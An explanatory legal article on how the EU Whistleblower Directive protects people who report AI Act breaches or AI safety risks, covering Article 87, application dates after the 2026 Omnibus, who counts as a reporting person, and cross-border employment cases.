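# EU whistleblower protection for people who report AI Act breaches and AI safety risks

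## What are the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act?

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing through their work and reports it inside the organisation, to an authority or to the public. Two European Union laws matter most for whistleblowers at AI companies in Europe. The Whistleblower Directive (the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) sets minimum protection for people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EU lawmakers adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or the Omnibus. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of AI Act breaches. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, this protection applies from 2 August 2026.

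### Regulations and directives

The AI Act is a regulation, which under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012 consolidated text) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The Whistleblower Directive, like any directive, binds each member state to a result but lets national authorities choose how to reach it. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains that each country must write a directive into its own law by a deadline, generally within two years. This step is called transposition. If a country fails to do it, the Commission can open infringement proceedings, a legal action against that country.

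The same AI Act text therefore applies to an AI company in Paris and in Warsaw, but its employees are protected by a French or a Polish statute. The Directive sets common minimum standards for these national laws, and member states may extend protection to areas of law that it leaves out. Some national laws fall short of the minimum. The deadline for transposition was December 2021, and by July 2025 every member state had at least formally adopted a law, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch, who work at two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Gaps in national law can harm workers, because under settled EU case law a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer. A worker's claim starts with the national statute, which national courts must interpret in light of the Directive as far as they can.

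### Why the EU adopted the Directive

In *Strengthening whistleblower protection at EU level* (2018), the European Commission made its case for stronger whistleblower protection by pointing to scandals including LuxLeaks (Luxembourg's secret tax deals with multinationals), Dieselgate (Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests) and Cambridge Analytica (the misuse of Facebook users' data). Many such cases came to light because someone spoke up about what they had seen at work.

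People who report misconduct at work often face retaliation. The Commission cited a 2016 survey of more than 10,000 workers in 13 countries, in which 33% had observed misconduct. Of those, 59% reported it, and 36% of the people who reported it experienced retaliation, or about 7% of everyone surveyed. Industry financed the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the Commission's own public consultation was consistent with them. Respondents named fear of legal and financial consequences more often than any other reason for staying silent. Lack of information also contributed, since 49% of respondents to a 2017 EU-wide poll did not know where they would report corruption.

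Before the Directive, the Commission counted only ten member states with comprehensive whistleblower legislation, including the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. Other countries protected only public employees, or only people who reported corruption. The Directive's recitals, the numbered reasons that precede its articles, describe how weak protection in one country damages enforcement in others when a breach crosses borders.

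The argument for the Directive was mainly about enforcement. The Commission also invoked freedom of expression, but Article 1 gives the Directive's purpose as better enforcement of EU law and policy in specific areas. According to the recitals, lawmakers chose areas where enforcement needed strengthening, too few insiders were reporting breaches, and breaches could seriously harm the public. A study for the Commission had estimated that weak whistleblower protection in public procurement alone cost the EU between €5.8 billion and €9.6 billion a year in lost benefits.

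The Directive covers breaches in listed areas of EU law, including product safety, consumer protection, data protection, public health, the environment and financial services. It protects reporting persons, meaning people who report or publicly disclose information on breaches that they acquired through work. They can be employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants or former staff. They can make an internal report to their organisation, an external report to a competent authority or, under stricter conditions, a public disclosure. The Directive protects them from retaliation, which is any act or omission at work that is prompted by the report and causes them unjustified detriment. A reporting person who turns out to be wrong keeps this protection if they had reasonable grounds at the time to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope.

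### What the AI Act regulates

Duties under the AI Act depend on a company's role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, contains the current definitions. A provider is a person or body that builds or commissions an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market under its own brand, even if it charges nothing. Putting an AI system into service under its own brand also makes a company that system's provider. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses it to screen candidates is a deployer.

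The AI Act's strictest rules are bans. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

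High-risk systems are legal but subject to detailed requirements. They include AI that scores exams, sorts CVs, decides on credit or serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure or robot-assisted surgery. Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The Omnibus delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. This affects would-be whistleblowers because a provider that falls short of a requirement before its starting date has not yet broken it.

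A lighter set of transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes their aim as helping people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content.

The remaining rules concern general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers added these rules after the first draft of the AI Act, as generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the law. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems and applications. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before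 placing them on the market.

Providers of all these models must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, which has to meet three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. A model that could give a novice expert help with making a biological weapon would be a natural example. The negative effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a systemic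 risk can exist before anyone has been hurt.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act at EU level. In each member state, one or more market surveillance authorities enforce it. These are the national bodies that check whether products on the market comply with EU rules. The Omnibus and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* divide the work as follows.

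| What is at issue | Who enforces |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or another provider in the same corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions, including systems related to certain regulated products and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions |
| AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
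| Other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office thus normally supervises a chatbot that a model developer builds on its own model, while a national authority normally supervises a hiring tool that a start-up builds on someone else's model. Even when the AI Office supervises a system, national authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group.

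National authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrective measures and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement. The AI Office has had comparable powers over model providers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogue with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

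### Why insiders matter

Much of what the AI Act requires of model developers is not visible outside the company. Anyone can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine, but an outsider cannot easily check whether a provider carried out a serious risk assessment before a release, what its tests found, or whether managers overrode the result. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity protection, which outsiders might discover only after a theft.

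The AI Office's own powers only partly close this gap. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls the power to request information the foundation of the whole arrangement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the company trained it. But most of that information comes from the company under scrutiny, and officials have to know what to ask for. Christoph also describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Insiders can tell such a unit where to look, and OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, notes that the Commission now offers whistleblowers confidential reporting tools.

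EU lawmakers had already accepted this reasoning for ordinary products. The Directive's recitals describe businesses that make and distribute products as the primary source of evidence about unsafe ones, which makes reports from their staff highly valuable. Evidence from other industries is encouraging but harder to apply here. Koivula and Koch credit the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme with more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010, but that programme pays informants a share of the money, while the Directive offers them only protection.

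### Breaches and risks

The Directive protects people who report breaches, which may not include everyone who reports an AI safety risk. It defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful under a covered EU law or that defeats the object or purpose of that law's rules. A worker may report a reasonable suspicion, or a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, but the report must still relate to one of those rules. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a company can create a great deal of risk lawfully.

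In 2014 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended wider protection, covering people who report "threats or harm to the public interest". The Commission drew on that recommendation for its proposal, and the same phrase appears in the first sentence of the Directive's recitals. The next sentence narrows the subject to breaches of Union law. That was a logical choice for a law about enforcement, but many of the concerns that AI workers raise are about dangers that the rules may not yet cover.

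Suppose an engineer discovers that her company released a highly capable model without the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. She has a breach to report. An engineer at another company sees that its assessment met every requirement, but believes that the tests badly underestimate what the model can do. His warning may be more important, but it is much less clear that he has a breach to report. Before release, it is even less clear, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether people who report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would be protected at all.

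In a lawful-risk case, a worker discloses a serious safety risk although the company has broken no rule. To rely on the Directive, the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the reported conduct broke a rule or at least defeated its purpose. Otherwise, protection has to come from a broader national law, the European Convention on Human Rights or the employer's own promises.

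## When are reports of AI Act breaches covered by the Directive?

Article 87 of the AI Act provides that the Directive "shall apply" to reports of AI Act infringements and to the protection of the people who make them. Recital 172 gives only the reason, that these whistleblowers should have protection under EU law. *Article 87*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces both texts. The channels, deadlines and remedies all come from the Directive and the national laws that transpose it.

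Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, so at EU level the Directive now covers reports of AI Act breaches. A worker may still lack protection if her country's whistleblower law does not mention the AI Act, or if the duty her employer is neglecting does not apply yet.

### The missing entry in the Annex

Article 2 limits the Directive to three kinds of breaches of EU law: breaches that affect the EU's financial interests, breaches relating to the internal market, and breaches of the acts that the Annex lists under ten headings, from public procurement to network security. EU lawmakers usually bring a new law under the Directive by adding it to the Annex, as they did with the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and the 2023 regulation on crypto-assets. Both laws also contain a sentence much like Article 87 of the AI Act.

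The AI Act includes a sentence applying the Directive to reports of its breaches, but lawmakers did not add the Act to the Directive's Annex. The European Union's consolidated text of the Directive, dated 30 December 2024, does not include the AI Act among the six amending acts it lists. The Directive is also not among the nine laws that the AI Act's full title lists as amended. One of those nine is the directive on collective consumer lawsuits, which also relies on a list of covered acts, and lawmakers did add the AI Act to that list.

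Later legislation does not appear to have filled the gap. A paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lists a November 2024 regulation on products made with forced labour as the Directive's latest amendment. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act and two other regulations but not the Directive, and it did not change Article 87.

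The AI Act's omission from the Annex probably does little harm at EU level. A regulation and a directive have the same rank, so Article 87 can widen the Directive's scope without amending the Annex, and recital 172 makes the lawmakers' intention clear. The omission matters more in national law. If a country's statute copies the Annex or simply refers to it, a judge may find no mention of the AI Act in the statute or the Annex.

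### Using Article 87 against a private employer

An engineer could be dismissed after reporting that her company skipped a risk assessment required by the AI Act. If her national statute protects only reports about the laws it lists, and the AI Act is not one of them, it is an open question whether Article 87 of the AI Act is enough for her to win against a private employer.

The whistleblower's best argument is that Article 87 belongs to a regulation, and regulations can create obligations between private parties. In *Muñoz* (2002), a case about quality standards for table grapes, the EU's Court of Justice held that one trader could enforce a regulation against another in a civil court. On this view, Article 87 makes the Directive's ban on retaliation part of a regulation, so the ban binds her employer whatever the national list contains.

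However, the Directive consists largely of instructions to member states to prohibit retaliation, designate authorities and provide remedies. Article 87 extends those instructions to AI Act breaches, but a worker generally cannot enforce them against a private employer. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), for instance, the Court refused to let a consumer rely on a directive that Italy had failed to transpose to cancel her contract for an English correspondence course. If Article 87 worked differently, people who report AI Act breaches would have rights against private employers that people who report money laundering lack, and nothing in recital 172 suggests that lawmakers intended this. The second reading therefore seems stronger, though Article 87 has applied for only four months and the Court may still disagree.

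The engineer could still argue that the court must interpret national law in light of the Directive. This duty applies even in disputes between private parties, as the Court held in *Marleasing* (1990). How much this helps depends on how the legislator drafted its list of covered laws. A judge could read a general heading such as "product safety" to include the AI Act. But if the statute names each covered law by its number, adding another comes close to rewriting it, and the duty does not require a court to contradict a statute's clear wording. An engineer at a public body is better placed, because she can rely on the Directive's clear and unconditional provisions against the state as her employer. Anyone who suffers a loss because a state transposed EU law badly can also sue that state for damages, but this is slow and does not get them their job back.

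### Germany's amendment

Germany has removed the problem for its own workers. Its whistleblower statute, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), protects people who report the kinds of breach listed in § 2(1). The original list did not include the AI Act. An early draft of Germany's AI implementing law by the economics and justice ministries, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, already proposed changing the whistleblower statute to implement Article 87.

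The final version, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 began to apply. It adds item 10 to § 2(1), "breaches of provisions of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689", which covers the whole AI Act.

Germany's choice is only weak evidence that Article 87 is not enough on its own, since a careful legislator would update the list either way. It does show that the list is simple to update. Governments in some other member states may be slower, as Koivula and Koch warned before the start date. Delay matters little where national law protects reports about any breach of law or about harm to the public interest. A worker in a country with a closed list should check whether the current version names Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and, if it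 does not, take legal advice before reporting.

### Reports made before 2 August 2026

Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the general date of application set by Article 113 of the AI Act. Some of the duties that people might report breaches of applied earlier under Article 113's exceptions. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose AI models from August 2025. For up to eighteen months, a company could therefore break the AI Act while an employee who reported it had no explicit protection.

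The Commission opened a whistleblowing tool for the AI Act in November 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that the Directive's protection covers AI Act reports only from 2 August 2026 onwards. The Commission added that some AI-related activities already fell within the Directive's scope through the rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy and personal data, or information security. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* puts the Commission's position slightly less strictly, saying that protection would "not automatically apply" before that date. Until then, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep their identities confidential.

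This partial cover could protect an employee well or not at all, depending on what they reported. An employee who revealed that a company was training a model on customers' private messages without a legal basis was reporting a data protection breach, which the Directive already covered. But one who revealed that the company had never assessed its model's systemic risks would have struggled to find another EU law requiring that assessment.

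The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) went further in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), where it argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law and that the Directive therefore covered it from the start. This argument has some support, because the AI Act uses the EU's system for checking products, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises.

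The wording of the Annex gives AIWI's argument less support. Its product safety part covers only the general product safety rules, some sector-specific laws, and legislation on manufactured products "as listed in" the annexes to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance regulation. EU lawmakers did not amend that regulation through the AI Act, so they did not add the Act to those annexes. They did add the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, when they adopted it four months later. AIWI's argument is weakest for general-purpose AI models, which are hard to describe as manufactured products and are the models that most concern people who work on frontier AI.

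A worker could also argue, though not very convincingly, that AI Act breaches fall under the Directive's separate category of breaches "relating to the internal market", because the Act aims to improve how that market functions. Many EU laws have that aim, and if it were enough, lawmakers would hardly have needed the long list in the Annex.

In the same post, AIWI told insiders that they would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026, except in cases that other EU laws already covered, so it was not asking them to rely on its theory. The theory is still useful as a fallback for someone who suffered retaliation over a report made before August 2026, or whose national list includes product safety but not the AI Act.

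The Commission ties protection to the date of the report. A worker who reports today that her company broke the model rules in October 2025 should qualify, because those rules already applied then and Article 87 now covers her report. A worker who reported in spring 2026 and lost his job that autumn has a harder case, but his position improves if he reported again after 2 August and can link the dismissal to the second report.

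### Which duties apply, and from when

A worker also needs to know whether the rule she has in mind applies yet. The table gives the dates after the Omnibus.

| Duty | Applies from | AI systems and models already on the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No exemption |
| Measures to support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 | No exemption |
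| Duties for general-purpose AI models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Generators released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |
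| Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 | Apply only after a significant design change; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems tied to regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Same as above |

A duty can apply before an authority can enforce it. For general-purpose models, the gap was a year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office spent that year supporting implementation and holding compliance dialogues. A provider that ignored the rules during that time was still in breach, and a worker who reports the breach does not need to show that anyone could have fined the provider.

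The transition for older models covers only those that providers placed on the market before August 2025, most of which are no longer near the frontier. Models released in 2026 had to comply from the day they reached the EU market.

The transition for high-risk systems may matter more, because it has no general end date. Under the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. For a hiring tool launched in 2026, the most important fact might be that engineers have since rebuilt how it ranks candidates. The development team would know this, but outsiders would have trouble discovering it.

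### Reporting a breach before the duty applies

The Directive covers information about "actual or potential breaches, which occurred or are very likely to occur". It is unclear whether this includes a report, made in December 2026, that an employer is on course to breach rules that take effect a year later.

The Directive's definition requires a breach to be very likely, but does not require the duty to apply on the day of the report. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, although some parts do not apply yet, so the worker would be reporting a likely breach of existing law. This reading also fits the Directive's purpose, since a warning is more useful before a defective system reaches job applicants than afterwards.

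It is harder to show that a breach is "very likely". A company that has done nothing about the high-risk requirements by December 2026 can answer that it has a year left. It might also launch the product before the deadline and never have to meet the requirements. The Directive does cover conduct that defeats a law's purpose, and an early launch may look like evasion. But lawmakers wrote the grace period knowingly, so a company that uses it as written has a good defence. The dates can also change again, as they did in July.

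A report about a future breach is much stronger with evidence of a decision that would lead to it. An internal plan to launch a new hiring tool in January 2028 without the required human oversight would be good evidence, as would an instruction to prepare false test records for use after the deadline. A general impression that the company is behind schedule would probably not be enough. For an older general-purpose model, it becomes easier to argue that a breach is coming as August 2027 approaches, particularly if managers have decided to keep the model on the market and nobody has begun the required work.

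Workers may also get the dates wrong. The Omnibus, which postponed most high-risk requirements, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, only nine days before those requirements were due to start. An employee who relied on the old date and reported a missing high-risk assessment in the first week of August was mistaken about the law. The Directive could still protect her, since a court could well find that she had reasonable grounds for her belief, though the same mistake will be harder to excuse in 2027.

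## Who at an AI company is protected?

The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through their work, whatever their job title, pay or nationality. At an AI company, it covers staff, directors and people who work for the company's suppliers. It doesn't cover people with no work connection to the company, and it offers little protection to people whose jobs fall under the law of a non-EU country, such as most staff at the headquarters of American developers.

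### Who can report

Article 4 of the EU Directive covers "at least" the people it lists, so national laws may add categories but not remove any. The table shows how the list applies to AI work, with an example of a breach each person might report.

| Person | Provision | Possible report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employed researcher or engineer | Article 4(1)(a) | The company released a model without the required assessment of systemic risk |
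| Self-employed contractor | Article 4(1)(b) | The company left a contractor's most serious findings out of that assessment |
| Board member, including a non-executive | Article 4(1)(c) | Managers hid a serious incident from the AI Office |
| Shareholder | Article 4(1)(c) | A confidential investor briefing reveals that the company has no copyright policy |
| Intern or volunteer | Article 4(1)(c) | The public summary of training content omits a major source |
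| Employee of a data-labelling supplier | Article 4(1)(d) | The client is building a facial recognition database from images scraped off the internet |
| Former employee | Article 4(2) | The company broke the model rules before the employee left |
| Job applicant | Article 4(3) | The company used emotion recognition during the interview |

Whether someone is a worker depends on how they work, not on the label in their contract. The Directive's recitals describe a worker as a person who, for a certain time, performs services for and under the direction of someone else in return for pay. This includes part-time, fixed-term and agency staff. An engineer who is labelled an independent contractor but takes daily instructions from a manager at the company may well be a worker. The Directive covers her either way, but the distinction can matter if her client is outside the EU. Nationality makes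 no difference, so an engineer from India has the same rights as an EU citizen, even if her visa gives her employer extra leverage.

The Directive also covers information about organisations other than a person's own employer, if the person is or was in contact with them through work. A data labeller can therefore report the AI developer that sends the images, and a recruiter can report the provider of the hiring tool her employer uses.

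External red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and evaluators, who measure what it can do, usually qualify as self-employed people or as employees of a contractor. Some test models without pay. The recitals extend protection to unpaid work, but these testers may have to argue that they count as volunteers, a term the Directive does not define. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, reported that its members were unsure about the terms "volunteers" and "shareholders".

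The uncertainty about shareholders matters little to staff who hold equity, because the Directive covers them as workers while they are employed and as former workers afterwards. It matters more to outside investors. An investor who learns of a breach in a confidential briefing has a reasonable claim to protection. The Directive is not meant to protect people who report what is already fully public, so a shareholder who only read about the breach in a newspaper has no such claim.

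Compliance staff who investigate other people's reports may anger managers even though they have reported nothing themselves, and NEIWA notes that they lack specific protection.

National law can also be narrower than Article 4. The *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, reports the Commission's finding that some member states had left out trainees, volunteers, contractors or suppliers. Interns and data labellers in particular have reason to check their national statute before relying on the Directive's list.

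### The work-related context test

A reporting person must have acquired the information in a "work-related context". The Directive defines this as current or past work activities through which people acquire information on breaches, and in which they could suffer retaliation for reporting it. According to the recitals, whistleblowers need special protection because they depend economically on the organisation they report, whereas ordinary complainants and bystanders do not need it.

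The Directive therefore does not protect a member of the public who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or a hobbyist who discovers how to disable a model's safeguards. Professional researchers are harder to classify. A university researcher who studies a model as part of her job has a good argument that she meets the test if the developer funds her laboratory or gives her special access, because the developer could hurt her career by withdrawing either. Her argument is much weaker if she uses only the public version.

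A developer can close an independent researcher's account or threaten a lawsuit, and either could end a research project. The recitals' assumption that outsiders have nothing to fear therefore doesn't fit AI research well. Some of NEIWA's members want the Directive to cover anyone with information about a breach, wherever they learned it. According to the EESC, French law already protects people who learned of wrongdoing outside work, if they have personal knowledge of it.

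Outsiders can still complain to the AI Office. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint tool open to individuals and organisations, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves. The AI Office's separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but the Commission reserves it for people "professionally connected" to a provider. The Commission's FAQ, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), gives current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members as examples. It does not mention job applicants or suppliers' staff, but their protection from retaliation depends on Article 4, not on the FAQ.

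### Facilitators, relatives and connected companies

Employers can also punish the people around a whistleblower. Article 4(4) therefore extends the Directive's protective measures to facilitators, third persons such as colleagues and relatives, and legal entities connected with the whistleblower.

A facilitator is a natural person who assists a reporting person "in a work-related context" and whose assistance should be confidential. One example is a colleague who helps an engineer work out which AI Act duty the company has neglected. Trade union and employee representatives who advise a reporting person are also protected.

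A support organisation such as AIWI cannot be a facilitator because it is not a natural person, as Koivula and Koch point out. Its individual advisers are natural persons, but they may not qualify either. The recitals appear to describe facilitators as people with their own work connection to the whistleblower's employer or customer, which an adviser at a nonprofit usually lacks. France does protect organisations that help whistleblowers, including nonprofits.

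An AI agent cannot be a facilitator either. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Whistleblowing and the machine* whether the Directive protects people who delegate whistleblowing to AI agents, but do not answer the question. Someone who writes a report and has an agent submit it should still count as the reporting person, but this is less clear if the agent itself decides what to report.

A whistleblower's colleagues and relatives are protected if they could suffer retaliation in a work-related context. For example, a whistleblower's husband qualifies if he works on another team at the same developer, but normally not if he teaches at a local school, because the developer has no influence over his job.

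The Directive forbids retaliation against a legal entity that the reporting person works for, so a developer may not cancel its contract with an evaluation firm because one of the firm's employees reported the developer. This protection could matter a great deal to small evaluation firms. A firm that sent the report in its own name would be in a weaker position, because only a natural person can be a reporting person.

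### Staff of American developers

Many frontier AI developers are American companies with subsidiaries in the EU. The Directive has no rule about where a reporting person must live or work, but it takes effect through national statutes, so a worker needs to show that the law of a member state protects them in their job. For contracts connected to more than one country, courts in every member state except Denmark apply the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), or Rome I. Denmark applies an older convention with a similar rule for employees.

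Article 8 of Rome I lets an employer and an employee choose which country's law governs the contract, but the choice cannot deprive the employee of protections that "cannot be derogated from by agreement" under the law that would apply if they had not chosen one. That is normally the law of the country where, or from which, the employee habitually works. If a court cannot identify such a country, it applies the law of the country where the office that hired the employee is located. In either case, the court can instead apply the law of another country if the contract is more closely connected with it.

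Whistleblower protection should still apply if a contract is governed by foreign law, because Article 24 of the Directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights it provides.

Irish law protects an engineer who works in Dublin for the Irish subsidiary of a Californian developer, even if her contract chooses Californian law. She can also report a breach by the parent company if she is in contact with that company through her work. The AI Act binds providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, so she can report the breach even if managers in San Francisco made the decision that led to it. If the company sends her to San Francisco for a year and expects her to return, a court can still treat Ireland as her habitual place of work, even if she signs a new contract with the parent. If she moves permanently,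 she will probably lose Irish protection.

AIWI tells employees who live and work in California that they can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool but will not receive EU protection from retaliation. This is right for an ordinary Californian employee, because the protection comes from national statutes, and without some other link to the EU, no member state's law governs her employment. Article 4 has no territorial limit, and Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities, but neither provision removes the need for a national law that covers her. She would have to rely on the AI Office's confidentiality and on American law. AIWI notes that she may qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure.

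The third case is a researcher who lives in Lisbon and works remotely for an American developer under a contract that chooses Californian law. Koivula and Koch conclude that someone based in the EU on a non-EU contract is still covered. Rome I supports this conclusion, since choosing Californian law cannot remove the protection that Portuguese law gives to people who habitually work in Portugal. The Belgian Federal Public Service Employment's *The determination of the law applicable to the employment contract* explains the rule in the same way. AIWI's guidance, however, limits protection to people "whose contracts are governed under EU law", which could lead the researcher to think that he has none.

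The remote researcher's claim depends on whether his work in Portugal is temporary and how closely his contract is connected with the country. If he is spending two months in Lisbon before returning to Seattle, the work is temporary. Even after a longer stay, the developer could argue that the contract is more closely connected with the United States. In *Schlecker* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to give particular weight to where an employee pays income tax and belongs to social security and pension schemes. A researcher who does both in Portugal has a strong case. EU rules on jurisdiction also let him sue his American employer in Portugal, though he may struggle to collect any compensation if the company has no assets in the EU.

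Koivula and Koch also state that people outside the EU are covered if they have an EU employment contract, but this is less certain. If an engineer in California has a contract that expressly specifies Irish law, the choice is valid under Rome I, but the Irish whistleblower statute may have its own territorial limits, and Irish authorities have little power over a workplace in California. If the contract names an Irish company as the employer but doesn't specify a governing law, Californian law will normally apply. Similarly, a data labeller who works in Nairobi for a supplier there falls within Article 4, but Kenyan law normally governs her job.

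Self-employed contractors are more exposed than employees because Article 8 of Rome I does not apply to them. They and their clients can generally choose any law to govern the contract, and if they choose none, the law of the country where the contractor is based normally applies. If everything else about the contract is located in one country, choosing a foreign law does not displace that country's mandatory rules. That rule would help a red-teamer in Berlin whose client is a developer's German subsidiary. If her client is the American parent, she would have to persuade a court that German whistleblower protection is important enough to the public interest to override the choice of law, which Rome I allows only in exceptional circumstances. She may have a stronger argument that she is really an employee.

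There is little experience to show how courts and authorities will handle cross-border cases. When the EESC asked 40 organisations in five member states whether cross-border whistleblowing cases had gone better since the Directive, 34 were unsure and only two could offer examples. A NEIWA member said remedies are a problem even within the EU when a whistleblower lives in one member state and suffers retaliation in another, and proposed that countries recognise each other's whistleblowers.

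### National security, classified information and legal privilege

Article 3 of the Directive leaves national security to the member states. It specifically excludes reports about breaches of procurement rules that involve defence or security, unless the relevant EU laws cover them. An employee who reveals that a defence ministry bought an AI system without a proper tender may therefore have no protection under the Directive. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But a company that sells a model to both an army and the public must still follow the AI Act for the public version, and its staff can report breaches involving that version. Some member states go further and exclude whole groups of staff, such as members of the armed forces or intelligence services, according to NEIWA.

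The Directive also leaves intact the rules on classified information, which is information that the law requires people to protect from unauthorised access for security reasons. A developer cannot make a document classified by marking it "secret". But an employee who helps a government agency test whether a model could assist in a cyberattack may see classified results, and the Directive gives her no right to disclose them.

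Lawyers face a similar limit, because the Directive does not override the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and their clients. It therefore does not protect a developer's outside counsel who reveals the advice they gave about a risk assessment. Whether the same limit applies to in-house lawyers depends partly on national law. An engineer who has read a confidential legal memo is safer reporting the facts she knows from her own work than passing on the memo. The Directive also preserves medical confidentiality, which affects doctors who test healthcare AI on patient records. Other professionals, such as auditors, can qualify for protection when they disclose professionally confidential information that is necessary to reveal a breach.

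### Motive and anonymity

Under the recitals, a person's motives for reporting are irrelevant. A worker who resents a manager, wants a promotion or opposes the development of frontier AI altogether can still be protected if they had reasonable grounds for believing what they reported.

National laws may protect fewer people. The French definition of a whistleblower requires good faith and excludes people who report for direct financial consideration, and the EESC describes Danish protection as covering reports in good faith. These laws are compatible with the Directive on this point if courts take good faith to mean an honest belief, but courts that use it to examine motives would be adding a condition contrary to the recitals.

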